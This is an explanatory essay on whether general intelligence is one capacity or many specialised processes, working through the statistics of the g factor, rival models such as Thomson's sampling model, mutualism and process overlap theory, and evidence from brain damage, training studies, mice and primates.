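# Is general intelligence one capacity, or are minds collections of specialised algorithms?

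## What is in dispute when people ask whether general intelligence exists?

General intelligence, if it exists, is a capacity that a mind uses on many unrelated kinds of problem, especially new ones. The rival view is that a mind consists only of many specialised procedures, each good for one kind of job. The idea of general intelligence entered science in 1904, when the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared schoolchildren's marks with their results on simple tests, such as telling musical pitches apart, and proposed that one general factor contributed to all of them. Psychologists have argued about that factor ever since. Biologists have looked for it in mice, apes and birds, and AI researchers have looked for it in their own systems.

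People in this debate often misunderstand each other because they use the word "intelligence" for three different claims. The correlation claim is that individuals who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. The ranking claim is that kinds of mind, such as species or AI systems, can be put in order from less to more intelligent. The architecture claim is that, inside each mind, a single mechanism does most of the processing for most kinds of problem. Any of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for the others.

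### Definitions of intelligence

*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a long review of the animal evidence published with 28 commentaries, starts from the American psychologist Linda Gottfredson's 1997 definition of human intelligence. For Gottfredson, intelligence involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, grasping complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. She distinguishes it from book learning and skill at taking tests, and describes it as a broader ability to understand one's surroundings, to "catch on" and work out what to do.

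The usual definition of intelligence for animals leaves out abstract thought and complex ideas and mainly emphasises flexibility. An intelligent animal learns from interacting with the physical or social world, uses that knowledge to organise effective behaviour in familiar and unfamiliar settings, and solves new problems. Burkart and colleagues illustrate the importance of flexibility with digging wasps. A wasp stocking a hole with a larva and its prey must restart the whole sequence if it is interrupted, however far it had got, even though it looks clever when it measures the hole for size.

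Some of the commentators dislike these definitions. The cognitive scientist Franck Ramus calls Gottfredson's definition little more than a scholarly version of the everyday concept, with no guarantee that it matches what the tests measure. Robert Sternberg, a psychologist who has long opposed single-factor theories, would define intelligence as the ability to adapt to one's environment. He describes rural Kenyan children who could treat malaria with herbal medicines. Their teachers could not do this, but thought the children stupid because they did badly at school and on European-style tests.

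Gottfredson's definition and the animal definition both describe what a creature can do. Neither refers to correlations or requires a single mechanism. An animal with fifty separate procedures would qualify if together they could handle enough new problems. Two people can therefore accept the same definition and still disagree about all three claims.

### The correlation claim, and what cars have to do with it

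To look for a general factor, researchers give the same individuals a test battery, which is a set of different cognitive tasks, and calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tasks. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. It is near 1 when individuals who score high on one task also score high on the other, around 0 when the scores are unrelated, and negative when high scores on one task go with low scores on the other. If all the correlations are positive, the result is called a positive manifold. A standard calculation then summarises the correlations as one general factor, on which each individual has a score. When the scores come from individuals of one species, psychologists call this factor g.

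The positive manifold in people is, as Burkart and colleagues put it, one of the most replicated findings in the study of individual differences. The dispute begins when someone infers from this pattern in the scores that a corresponding capacity exists in the mind.

Cars show why that step is risky. Cars that accelerate fast plausibly also tend to brake well, since a maker who spends money on the engine usually spends some on the brakes. If so, road tests of a few hundred models would produce positively correlated scores and a general factor, and you could use the factor to predict how a car would do on a test it had not yet taken. But no single part of the car would supply "general quality", because the engine and the brakes are separate parts with different functions.

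The statistician Cosma Shalizi did something similar with real data in *g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), extracting the leading factor from ten attributes of car models. It correlated positively with price, engine size, number of passengers, length, wheelbase, weight, width, horsepower and turning radius, and negatively with fuel economy. In effect, it measured whether a car was bigger or smaller than average. Together with a second factor, which ran from sports cars to minivans, it described 83 per cent of the variance across models. Shalizi considered this only a convenient way to redescribe the data. He tested whether the two factors accounted for the correlations between attributes, such as fuel economy and horsepower, and found that they did not.

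A commenter on the forum LessWrong, in a discussion of *g, a statistical myth*, drew the opposite lesson, arguing that size is very much like a g for cars, since big cars can do more and need more fuel, much as big brains do. Size is a real property and explains why many of the measurements move together, so it would be wrong to call the factor an illusion. But size is not a component that steers or brakes the car. Similarly, a single cause can make individuals differ across many abilities without being a single mechanism that produces those abilities. People overlook this possibility when they argue as if g must be either a mental mechanism or a statistical artefact.

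Scores on different mental tests may correlate even in a species with no general problem-solver. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch point out that random changes to a complex system usually make it worse, so a mutation that affects several mental abilities will tend to lower all of them. Individuals with more of these mutations would then do somewhat worse on every test.

### The ranking claim

Differences between species, or between AI systems, need not follow the pattern found among individuals. In an invented example, three rats score 8, 9 and 10 on a maze test and 3, 4 and 5 on a test of opening latches. Three crows score 3, 4 and 5 on the maze and 8, 9 and 10 on the latches. The animals are listed in the same order for both tests, so the correlation within each species is a perfect 1. Yet the scores don't show which species is more intelligent, and the correlation across all six animals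 is about −0.8. The correlation claim therefore holds within both species, but the ranking claim fails between them.

Two things can also be easy to rank when neither has a general mechanism. This year's model of a phone may have a better camera, battery and reception than a ten-year-old model, so it ranks higher, but separate parts do those jobs. And since all phones of one model are meant to be identical, they hardly vary, which leaves little for a factor to summarise within a model.

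Researchers who compare species sometimes extract a general factor from the differences between them. Several papers call it G, which is easily confused with the g of individual differences, so "between-species factor" is a clearer name. David Lewis, Laith Al-Shawaf and Mike Anderson complain that discussions of this factor tend to merge three questions that may have different answers: whether species vary in this way, whether that variation is related to the variation among people, and why either exists. For instance, an ancestral environment full of hard problems might explain why one species outdoes another, while mutations might explain the differences among members of that species.

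### The architecture claim

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that turns an input into an output. A mechanism is domain-general if a mind can use it on many kinds of problems, and domain-specific if it works only on the kind of problem it evolved or was built to solve. For example, natural selection may give a bird an excellent memory for where it has stored food without making it any better at anything else.

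A module is a specialised mental mechanism, but authors differ on how isolated and how innate it has to be. Under the strict definition the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out in 1983, a module is fast and automatic, and the rest of the mind cannot interfere with it. Optical illusions are the standard example, because you can know that two lines are equally long and still see one as longer. Other authors use the word broadly enough to include specialised learning systems, which makes "the mind consists of modules" a much weaker claim.

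Suppose every member of a species has exactly the same general learner, grows up in exactly the same conditions, and relies on that learner alone for every task. The architecture claim is then completely true of the species. If the animals take a battery of tests, one a week, their scores will still differ slightly because of accidents, such as one animal being sleepy on the day of the maze and another getting lucky with the latch. These accidents are unrelated, so the correlations between tests will be close to zero and no general factor will appear. Correlations between test scores reflect how individuals differ, and these animals all have the same general ability. A researcher who had only the scores might wrongly conclude that the species had no general ability.

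At least one well-known theory has been criticised for treating differences between people as evidence of a mechanism they share. The evolutionary psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that g is an information-processing mechanism that the human species evolved. Borsboom and Dolan replied in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation* (2006) that all the empirical support for g concerns differences between people, so the positive manifold is not evidence for a mechanism that everyone shares. Kanazawa answered that walking on two legs is a universal human adaptation, yet people differ in how fast they run, so general intelligence could also be both universal and variable, and g could serve as a measure of it. Penke, Borsboom and colleagues rejected this inference in *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested* (2011). Kanazawa is surely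 right that a trait can be both universal and variable, but differences in running speed reveal very little about how humans manage to walk upright, and nobody would infer from them that humans walk on two legs.

*What is causal about individual differences?* (Borsboom, 2015) discusses the same issue more generally. In 2003, Borsboom and two colleagues had argued that the standard statistical models of test scores are causal only in a between-person sense. Differences in the underlying factor may cause differences in scores, even though the factor does nothing inside any single person. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a cause must operate within individuals. Even if Weinberger is right about causation, you cannot learn what is inside one person from a model fitted to differences between people.

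Ruben Arslan and colleagues state that if the individuals of a species vary in some core general ability, their scores should show a g, but finding a g does not imply that a core ability produced it. Ramus goes further and argues that a positive manifold can arise in an entirely modular mind, since even modules that evolved for different purposes have to share genes, brain properties and an upbringing.

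### Who asserts and who denies each claim

Hardly anyone denies the correlation claim for human test scores. Even Shalizi, who thinks g is a myth, accepts that almost any battery of mental tests will yield positive correlations. Howard Gardner, known for the theory of multiple intelligences, accepts the claim for pencil-and-paper tests, but he thinks they mostly sample skills that schools reward and says that nobody has comparable tests of musical or social ability. The claim is unsettled for other animals. Burkart and colleagues judge the studies consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, while Ludwig Huber, who studies animal cognition in Vienna, finds no rigorous tests that support this. Ramus, among the most confident about the correlations, expects a g in probably every organism with a nervous system, but he is also among the firmest opponents of inferring a general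 mechanism from them.

People disagree more sharply about the ranking claim. Burkart and colleagues think the evidence for a between-species factor is strongest in primates and birds. Sternberg sees such comparisons as a version of the old Great Chain of Being, which places humans at the top of the earthly creatures and grades the rest by their resemblance to us. Gardner would rather describe each species by its own strong and weak intelligences. Arden and Zietsch accept that some species are more generalist than others (raccoons more than koalas, for example) but warn against ranking them, because "a smart elephant makes a lousy bat". The psychologist Euan Macphail raised a more radical doubt in the 1980s, arguing that apparent differences in learning ability among nonhuman species might really be differences in senses, movement or motivation. Charles Locurto thinks nobody has yet done the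 laborious experiments needed to rule this out.

On architecture, Spearman came close to asserting a general mechanism. Locurto reads him as taking g to be a single process, something like mental energy. Kanazawa's view, as Penke and colleagues summarise it, is that general intelligence is a domain-specific adaptation to evolutionary novelty, meaning problems that human ancestors did not regularly face. The strongest advocates of "massive modularity", such as the anthropologist Dan Sperber, hold that the mind consists only of modules. Most of the commentators stand somewhere in between. Burkart and colleagues defend a mixture of evolved modules and skills that animals build up through general learning. Marc Hauser objects that the supposed opposition was never real, since people who study modules have always allowed for general processes like working memory. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway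 deny that g is an ability and treat it as a by-product of tests that draw on overlapping processes. But they accept fluid intelligence, the ability to solve complex new problems without a stored answer, as a plausible domain-general capacity.

Writers on AI often use "general intelligence" in another sense, to mean whatever lets people, but not chimpanzees, master so many subjects for which evolution gave them no instincts. This usage combines a ranking with a guess about how the mind is built, and has almost nothing to do with differences between individual people. Much the same is true of the public dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general at all, which correlations between people's test scores could not settle.

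## What does a general factor in test scores show about the mind behind it?

Spearman's 1904 evidence came from very few children, including no more than 33 boys at one preparatory school. For these boys he had marks in Classics, French, English and mathematics, a measure of how finely each boy could tell musical pitches apart, and a ranking of musical talent. The fifteen correlations among these six measures averaged 0.61, ranging from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent to 0.83 between Classics and French. Spearman attributed the correlations to one common function, though his wording allowed for a group of functions, and psychologists still disagree about whether it is one function or a group.

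### A short battery makes a general factor look strong

Researchers usually report the strength of a general factor as a percentage of variance, which is easy to misread. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. If every test is rescaled to have a variance of 1, a battery of k tests has a total variance of k. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of this total as possible, given that the squared weights must add up to 1.

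Suppose that every pair of tests correlates at the same positive value, r. No test then deserves more weight than another, so each gets a weight of 1/√k. The plain sum of the scores has a variance of k, one for each test, plus r for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of tests. The weights divide this by k, which leaves 1 + (k − 1)r. As a share of the total variance, the component therefore takes:

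(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

For four tests that correlate at 0.36, that is (1 + 3 × 0.36)/4, or 52 per cent.

| Number of tests | Correlation between each pair | Share taken by first principal component | Share due to a common factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.36 | 52% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.185 | 39% | 18.5% |
| 10 | 0.185 | 27% | 18.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 0% |

The correlations in the second and third rows are identical, yet the component looks much stronger in the shorter battery. Rewriting the formula as r + (1 − r)/k shows why. The second term is there because the largest of four components must account for at least a quarter of the variance, even if the tests share nothing, and this term shrinks as the battery grows.

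According to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component usually accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test batteries. With ten tests, this requires average correlations of roughly 0.33 to 0.56. In a battery of four tests, correlations only about half as large are enough to produce a share of 39 per cent, close to the human range.

### A component summarises scores, and a common factor is a guess about their cause

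A principal component is arithmetic on the scores, and nobody has to believe anything about the mind to calculate one. A common factor is a hypothesis about where the scores came from. In Spearman's version, a person's score on test i is:

scoreᵢ = λᵢg + sᵢ

Here g is the person's level on the general factor, and the loading λᵢ is how strongly test i depends on it. The last term, sᵢ, covers everything particular to that test, including luck on the day. These terms are unrelated across tests, so only g can make two tests correlate. With g and the scores rescaled to a variance of 1, the correlation between tests i and j is λᵢλⱼ, so two tests with loadings of 0.6 have a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

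The factor accounts for 0.6², or 36 per cent, of the variance in each test, however many tests there are. The component's 52 per cent is larger because a weighted sum of four scores also includes some of the variance specific to each test. When the four tests are uncorrelated, a component still accounts for 25 per cent of the variance, while the common factor accounts for none.

The factor model can be tested against data. If a single factor causes every correlation, then the correlation of mathematics with a third measure, divided by the correlation of pitch with that measure, should be the same whichever third measure you choose. At the school Spearman studied, the ratio was 1.06 with Classics, 1.03 with French, 1.19 with English and 1.28 with music. That is fairly constant for so few boys, and Spearman treated this kind of regularity as proof of a general factor.

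Finding a general factor in test scores does not by itself show that a single capacity produces them. Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, point out that whenever all the correlations between tests are positive, algebra guarantees a general factor on which every test loads positively. They conclude that psychologists have to explain the positive correlations, and that the general factor, g, adds no further fact on its own.

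### Four different minds that produce the same scores

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.36, a single common cause with loadings of 0.6 can fully explain the correlations. That cause might be Spearman's "mental energy", or something more biological, such as how fast nerves conduct signals.

Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist who argued with Spearman for decades, showed that a mind without a general factor could still pass Spearman's test for one. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, simulated scores on ten mental tests with dice. Each die stood for some element of the mind, and the score on a test was the total of the dice assigned to it. Of the 145 dice, 109 were assigned to one test each. The other 36 were each assigned to several tests, but never more than five, so no element was common to all ten.

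Thomson and his students threw the whole set 36 times, once for each imaginary boy, and applied Spearman's own criterion to the totals. A general factor should have given a value near 1, and they got 1.04. The correlations expected from this arrangement differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a battery with a real general factor. Thomson estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand subjects to begin to tell which of the two had produced a set of scores. He thought the mathematics left it entirely open whether general ability was real.

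Thomson had arranged those dice by hand, and Spearman objected to the arrangement. In later versions, each test drew its elements at random from a common pool. The correlation between two sums of independent elements is the number of elements they share, divided by the square root of the product of the number in each sum. If each test draws 36 elements from a pool of 100, two tests will share about 36 × 36/100, or 13. Dividing 13 by 36 gives 0.36, the same correlation as before. Some pairs will share 11 or 15, but this variation becomes tiny if the pool holds thousands of elements.

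If you add up all hundred elements for each person, the total correlates with each test at 36/√(36 × 100) = 0.6, the same as the loading in the common-cause model. So g is a real quantity in this mind, the average quality of a person's elements, even though no part of the mind does general thinking.

In 2006 van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed that abilities begin unrelated and become correlated because they help each other to grow. Better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make memory more efficient. They called this mutualism and borrowed its equation from ecology, where it describes species that benefit one another:

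dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability xᵢ grows. With the first term on the right alone, the ability would grow at a speed set by aᵢ and level off at a ceiling Kᵢ, which reflects biological limits. The second term adds the growth that every other ability xⱼ contributes, with Mᵢⱼ as the strength of the effect. When growth stops, the left side is zero and the equation reduces to xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends at its own ceiling plus whatever the others contributed.

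Suppose there are four abilities, every M is 0.125, and the ceilings vary independently from person to person. Solving the four equations shows that each ability's level is proportional to its own ceiling plus a fifth of the sum of all four ceilings. All four abilities include that same fifth, so they correlate at 0.36. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen processes each and every M at 0.05. The correlations were near 0.5, and a model with one common factor fitted the data well. Two of these simulated people may have the same high total for different reasons, one because of excellent memory ceilings and the other because of excellent language ceilings.

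Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory is similar to Thomson's model but more specific, since Thomson never said what his elements were. Kovacs and Conway propose that a test item draws on some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions, and on some specialised ones, such as verbal or spatial processes. In their account, tests with very different content correlate because they share executive processes, though no single process is used in every item. Tests with similar content correlate more strongly because they share specialised processes too.

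In *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) write the theory as an equation for the chance that a person answers an item correctly. Each process that the item uses contributes a term a(θ − b), where θ is the person's ability on that process, b is the difficulty of the item, and a is how sharply the item separates strong from weak performers. Adding these terms within each domain, such as executive or spatial, gives a sum S. The person clears the domain with probability eˢ/(1 + eˢ), and the chance of a correct answer is the product of these probabilities over all the domains involved.

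Strength in one spatial process can make up for weakness in another, but not for an executive failure. Someone with a 90 per cent chance of completing the executive part of a puzzle and a 50 per cent chance of completing the spatial part will solve it 45 per cent of the time. If their chance on the executive part falls to 30 per cent, they will solve the puzzle only 30 per cent of the time, even with perfect spatial ability. Executive processes limit performance on many tests in this way, so scores on all of those tests correlate. In a conference abstract, Kovacs and Conway report that scores simulated this way, with no single general ability, fit a model with the general factor, g, at the top.

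The simplest version of mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived the sampling model, and *Measuring mental capacity* (Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary, 2013) describes it as statistically indistinguishable from Spearman's model on existing data, although the two imply radically different brains. Testing more people won't settle a dispute between models that predict the same correlations.

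### Abilities form a hierarchy

Spearman's original model failed because the correlations between people's test scores are not all equal. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than either does with mental rotation. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a set of primary abilities that had nothing in common, but his model also failed because those abilities turned out to correlate.

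The usual description today has three levels. John Carroll's 1993 survey of factor studies put many narrow abilities at the bottom, a smaller number of broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, for unfamiliar problems, and crystallised knowledge, such as vocabulary. Psychologists have merged this scheme with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model. Some call it the best-supported theory of intelligence. Conway and colleagues agree that it describes the correlations very well but deny that it is a theory, since it does not explain what a person does when solving a problem.

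The hierarchy counts against the simplest version of each account, because neither a single factor plus test-specific variation nor Thomson's purely random draws can produce clusters of related tests. Process overlap theory explains the clusters by the specialised processes that similar tests share. Mutualism can produce them if abilities strengthen each other more within a cluster than between clusters. When van der Maas and colleagues set the strength of these effects, M, at 0.08 within four groups of abilities and 0.02 between them, the simulated scores fitted a hierarchical model with four group factors and g above them. So a good fit for a hierarchical model does not show that anything in the mind corresponds to its top level. A model can also leave g out and let the broad abilities correlate.

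### Is g just working memory?

Working memory holds information in mind while a person uses it, as in mental arithmetic. Scores on working-memory tasks correlate strongly with g, especially with fluid reasoning. In a 2020 study of 402 people with lasting damage to one part of the brain, Bowren, Adolphs and colleagues found that the factor for working memory and g were statistically the same.

The correlation between working memory and g helps identify which processes matter, but it doesn't settle whether there is one or several. For someone who believes in a causal g, working memory might be the mechanism. But Conway and colleagues describe working memory as a system with several parts, in which general processes control attention and separate verbal and spatial processes hold the material. Scores on different working memory tasks also correlate positively with one another, as scores on intelligence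 tests do. If working memory consists of several processes, then equating it with g means that g does too, which is roughly what process overlap theory claims.

### Brain damage, and two opposite readings of it

Brain damage ought to be better evidence about mechanisms than differences between people are, because it shows something about how abilities depend on each other within one person. But the two sides draw opposite conclusions from the same basic finding.

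Brain damage in one place can harm verbal ability and spare spatial ability, while damage elsewhere does the reverse. Kovacs and Conway take this as strong evidence against a general ability. They argue that if John is good at both vocabulary and mental rotation because he uses one ability for both, an injury should not be able to ruin only one of them. In *Testing the structure of human cognitive ability*, Protzko and Colom (2021) treat the same fact, that small lesions cause local and not global deficits, as evidence against process sampling and mutualism. They find it consistent with models that have g plus specific abilities, and possibly with one form of Thomson's theory. The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, who defended a causal g, had already cited very specific impairments against sampling.

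Protzko and Colom have a point about the simplest versions of the rival models. If tests share processes, destroying some of those processes should lower several scores at once, and if abilities support each other, a loss in one should spread to others. We can use the worked examples above to estimate the size of these losses.

If four tests each draw at random on 36 of 100 elements, about 38 elements will be used by only one test, or roughly nine per test. If one test's nine lie close together in the brain, a small lesion could damage that ability and spare the others. So sampling predicts general deficits only with an added assumption about where the elements are. In the mutualism example, lowering one ceiling lowers each of the other three abilities by a sixth as much, which a clinician could easily miss. And the abilities might help each other only while they are growing, in which case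 damage in adulthood would not spread.

Kovacs and Conway's argument has a similar gap. A g theorist could reply that John's verbal test requires both general ability and a verbal ability, and that the injury removed only the verbal one. Kovacs and Conway acknowledge this possible reply, but they doubt that the brain evidence leaves much room for a general ability. If the reply is to have content, some injuries should damage the general ability and lower scores on every test.

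Some brain injuries do seem to have broad effects. *On the low dimensionality of behavioral deficits* (Corbetta, Siegel and Shulman, 2018) describes growing evidence that stroke patients' deficits tend to occur together, so that a few dimensions capture much of the variation across patients. This challenges Protzko and Colom's starting point, as well as the expectation that damage to each part of the brain produces a separate symptom.

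The most recent large test, *Cognition disconnected* (Sozer, Griffis and colleagues, August 2026), analysed 473 patients with focal brain damage who had taken most of a set of 23 cognitive tests. It compared two models, one in which broad abilities such as language and memory merely correlate, and another in which every test depends on g as well as on specific abilities. The model with g fitted better, scoring 0.948 against 0.912 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. Lower g was associated with damage around the junction of the left temporal, parietal and occipital lobes, and with damage to the left hemisphere's white matter, the wiring that connects distant regions. Separating g from the specific abilities reduced the overlap between the brain maps for those abilities.

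This is good evidence that damage in certain places lowers performance broadly, and that specific abilities also depend on their own brain structures. It is weaker evidence for a single general mechanism, because damage to wiring shared by many separate processes would produce the same broad deficit. The left-sided location may also reflect language, since about half of the 23 tests rely on words and a patient who struggles with language will do badly on many of them. The better fit doesn't establish a general ability either, because models with g also fit scores simulated without one.

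### What happens when one ability improves

Training can provide clearer evidence than injury because researchers can choose at random who gets it. They look for transfer, which is improvement on one task after training on another. If g is working-memory capacity and practice raises that capacity, reasoning scores should rise too. Strong mutualism between adult abilities also predicts some transfer. If g reflects a fixed biological property, practice should improve little beyond the practised task. Under sampling, training can transfer only as far as the two tasks share elements that practice can improve.

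Trials of working-memory training have mostly found gains on the practised tasks and closely similar ones, with little or no reliable gain on reasoning tests when the comparison group also did something demanding. Defenders of a causal g expected this result, and it is evidence against the idea that exercising one part of general intelligence can raise the whole. But it does not show that a general mechanism exists, because a mind made only of specialised skills would show the same lack of transfer. It also does not count against mutualism in childhood, since one ability may support another while both are developing and have little effect on it twenty years later.

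Average test scores rose over the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect, but Kovacs and Conway stress that the rise was uneven. Scores on tests of fluid reasoning, such as the abstract pattern puzzles in Raven's Progressive Matrices, rose by as much as 15 IQ points in a generation, while scores for vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by 2 or 3 points in half a century. If a single ability had risen, scores should have risen together on all the tests that depend heavily on it. Some g theorists accept this and answer that the Flynn effect is not a change in g, a claim that James Flynn himself disputed.

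### Brain regions that many tasks use

Brain imaging has found a system that looks domain-general. The multiple-demand network, a set of regions in the frontal and parietal lobes on both sides of the brain, becomes active when people do many different kinds of difficult task. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every task uses only its own specialised machinery.

Activity in the network during a task does not prove that the task needs it, so lesion studies are useful here too. *White matter disconnection of left multiple demand network* (2023) covers 643 patients in three groups. Two groups took a trail-making test, which involves switching between numbers and letters. The third took the Stroop test, which involves naming the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The study links poor cognitive control to lesions that cut the network's connections in the left hemisphere.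 It also tested whether a pattern learned from one group's trail-making scores carried over to the other trail-making group, and then to the Stroop scores.

Both tests measure executive functions, and the researchers subtracted out each patient's general processing performance, so the study is about control rather than g as a whole. The finding fits well with process overlap theory, which puts executive processes at the centre. A causal g theorist can also accept it and say that the network is where g operates. The two sides then disagree about whether to call a network of several cooperating processes "one ability", which is partly a matter of words. The evidence supports the existence of control processes that many tasks use, but it is less certain that these processes vary together, as one capacity would. Conway and colleagues admit that their theory has so far treated the executive system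 as a black box, and that researchers disagree about how many executive processes there are.

### How defenders of a causal g reply

A 2016 reply to Kovacs and Conway states its argument in its title, *A g Theorist on Why Kovacs and Conway's Process Overlap Theory Amplifies, Not Opposes, g Theory*. If executive processes limit performance on nearly every demanding test, a g theorist may think Kovacs and Conway have described general intelligence but refused to call it that.

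Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, makes a related objection to Thomson. In Thomson's later sampling model, any element may contribute to any test, so Tredoux regards each element as a small piece of general ability. On this view, Thomson assumed g in many small pieces instead of explaining it away. Tredoux adds that hard problems have steps that depend on each other, so something must organise the work, and adding more independent elements would not solve the problem.

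Tredoux is right that the total of the elements behaves exactly like g. But the objection does not apply to Thomson's 1916 dice experiment, in which no element entered more than half of the tests and the scores still passed for evidence of a general factor. Elements of fairly narrow use can therefore produce such scores if they overlap in a suitable way. The point about organisation is stronger, and it favours theories with executive processes over Thomson's unstructured pool of elements.

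Jensen and Eysenck also objected that some very narrow tests load heavily on g. Eysenck (1987) inferred from Thomson's theory that a test's loading should be proportional to the number of elements it uses, and a simple, narrow test should use few. This is a problem for random sampling but not for process overlap theory, because a narrow test can still make heavy demands on attention.

Defenders of g can also point out that different batteries measure nearly the same factor. Krakauer cites work in which g factors from independently built batteries correlate above 0.95. A single common cause would explain these correlations, but the sampling model also predicts them when each battery draws on the whole pool of elements, because tests in different batteries then share as many elements as tests in the same battery.

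Some defenders of a causal g don't believe in a general mechanism. Jensen thought g reflected some property that affects every mental process, such as the speed of mental operations. He denied that g is itself a mental process, since a factor appears only when you compare many people. His view is compatible with the evidence from local lesions and the lack of transfer, since a small injury or a month of practice need not change the speed of the whole brain.

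This account depends on finding the property. Kovacs and Conway call the condition of the white matter a promising candidate, but report that it explains only about 10 per cent of the variance in g. The rest may come from many other biological influences, each with a small effect on many abilities. The more of these influences there are, the harder it is to distinguish this version of g from Thomson's elements.

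## Do animals that do well on one task do well on others?

On average they do, but the tendency is weak. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tasks. The mean correlation was 0.185 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). If five tests all correlated with each other at 0.185, the first principal component would account for 35 per cent of the variance in scores, or between 27 and 43 per cent across the confidence interval.

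Most of the percentages that researchers report as evidence of g in a single species fall in or near that range. A study that reports g from a battery of tests and a meta-analysis that reports weak correlations can therefore be describing the same data.

The usual standard for finding g in animals is also easy to meet. According to *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, researchers look for a single factor on which every task loads positively and which explains more than 30 per cent of the variance. With four tests, an average correlation of 0.07 is enough for the first component to explain 30 per cent of the variance.

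Small samples make the standard even easier to meet. If 22 animals take four unrelated tests, the correlations between the tests will typically differ from zero by about 0.2 by chance. The first component captures these chance correlations, so on average it explains about 37 per cent of the variance instead of 25, and the percentage means little without the sample size. All four tests will load on that component in the same direction one time in eight.

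### Mice

The longest series of experiments comes from Louis Matzel's laboratory at Rutgers University. Many laboratory mice are almost genetically identical, so Matzel's group used a more varied strain to get larger differences between individuals. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* (Sauce and Matzel, 2013) describes the group's first study, from 2003, in which 56 mice did five learning tasks. The mice had to find a platform hidden under water, follow a smell to food, stay still to avoid bright light and noise, learn that a signal predicted something unpleasant, and keep track of their own route. The tasks involve different senses, movements and motives, yet all the scores correlated positively and one factor explained 38 per cent of the variance. If the tasks had been unrelated, one factor would still have explained about 27 per cent in a sample of that size.

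In *Individual Differences in Animal Intelligence*, Matzel, Wass and Kolata report a robust general factor in batteries of up to eight tasks. Other laboratories have also found one.

The strength of the factor is harder to establish, because laboratories calculate it in different ways, sometimes within one paper. In *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, Wass, Sauce and colleagues (2018) gave the same four tasks to 98 mice and then to another 32. The average correlation between tasks was 0.23 in both groups, but they report a general factor that explains 31 per cent of the variance in the first group and 43 per cent in the second. The 31 per cent appears to be the share explained by a common factor, while the 43 per cent is the share explained by a principal component. A principal component calculated from the first group's published correlations explains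 about 44 per cent.

The individual correlations vary much more than the averages. In the larger group, learning a maze correlated at 0.50 with learning to stay still, but learning to tell odours apart correlated with the other three tasks at only 0.08 to 0.15. A mouse's maze score therefore partly predicts whether it will learn to stay still, but barely predicts how well it will learn to tell odours apart.

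All of these tasks measure how fast a mouse learns, so the factor might be specific to learning. To check, Matzel's group tested the mice on something closer to reasoning. They trained mice in a maze that branched like a decision tree. Once performance stopped improving, they measured how efficiently each mouse searched the maze. Efficiency correlated at 0.60 with the general learning score. An efficient search also requires remembering which places are already empty, so they designed a second test that required almost no short-term memory.

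In that test, mice first learned pairs of small plastic animals. A mouse saw one object and then looked for food under its partner. They trained for weeks, until all the mice made almost no errors. Then the experimenters showed each mouse an object it had never seen and let it search among several familiar objects and one new one. A mouse that reasons by exclusion should look under the new object, since the familiar ones already have partners. Success correlated at 0.44 with general learning. This is good evidence that the factor covers more than learning speed, but a mouse that liked new things could also have chosen correctly, and Matzel's group had already found that more exploratory mice tend to be better learners.

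### Monkeys, apes and lemurs

Primate batteries cover more kinds of task than the mouse batteries, usually with fewer animals. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 22 cotton-top tamarins (small South American monkeys) 11 tasks, including reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart and getting food out of a puzzle. They conclude that a general factor had a small but real influence on every task. The tasks' loadings on this factor ranged from 0.25 to 0.54, and it accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in an average task.

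The model used by Banerjee and colleagues could not produce a negative loading, because it calculates each loading as the square root of a share of variance. They stress that every loading was positive and every interval excluded zero, but a simulation provides better evidence. Estimates of the monkeys' general ability correctly predicted which of two monkeys would do better on a task 64.5 per cent of the time. Random scores predicted that well in only 2.4 per cent of 10,000 runs. So tamarins that do well on one task probably have a slight tendency to do well on others.

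Studies of chimpanzees have given mixed results. In 2010, Esther Herrmann and colleagues compared young children with 106 chimpanzees on 15 kinds of physical and social problem. A single factor could not account for the chimpanzees' scores. They were best described by one factor for spatial tasks and another for two physical and two social tasks, with the remaining tasks belonging to neither. But in 2014, William Hopkins and colleagues extracted a general score from tests of 99 chimpanzees, and estimated that genetic differences explained about half of its variation.

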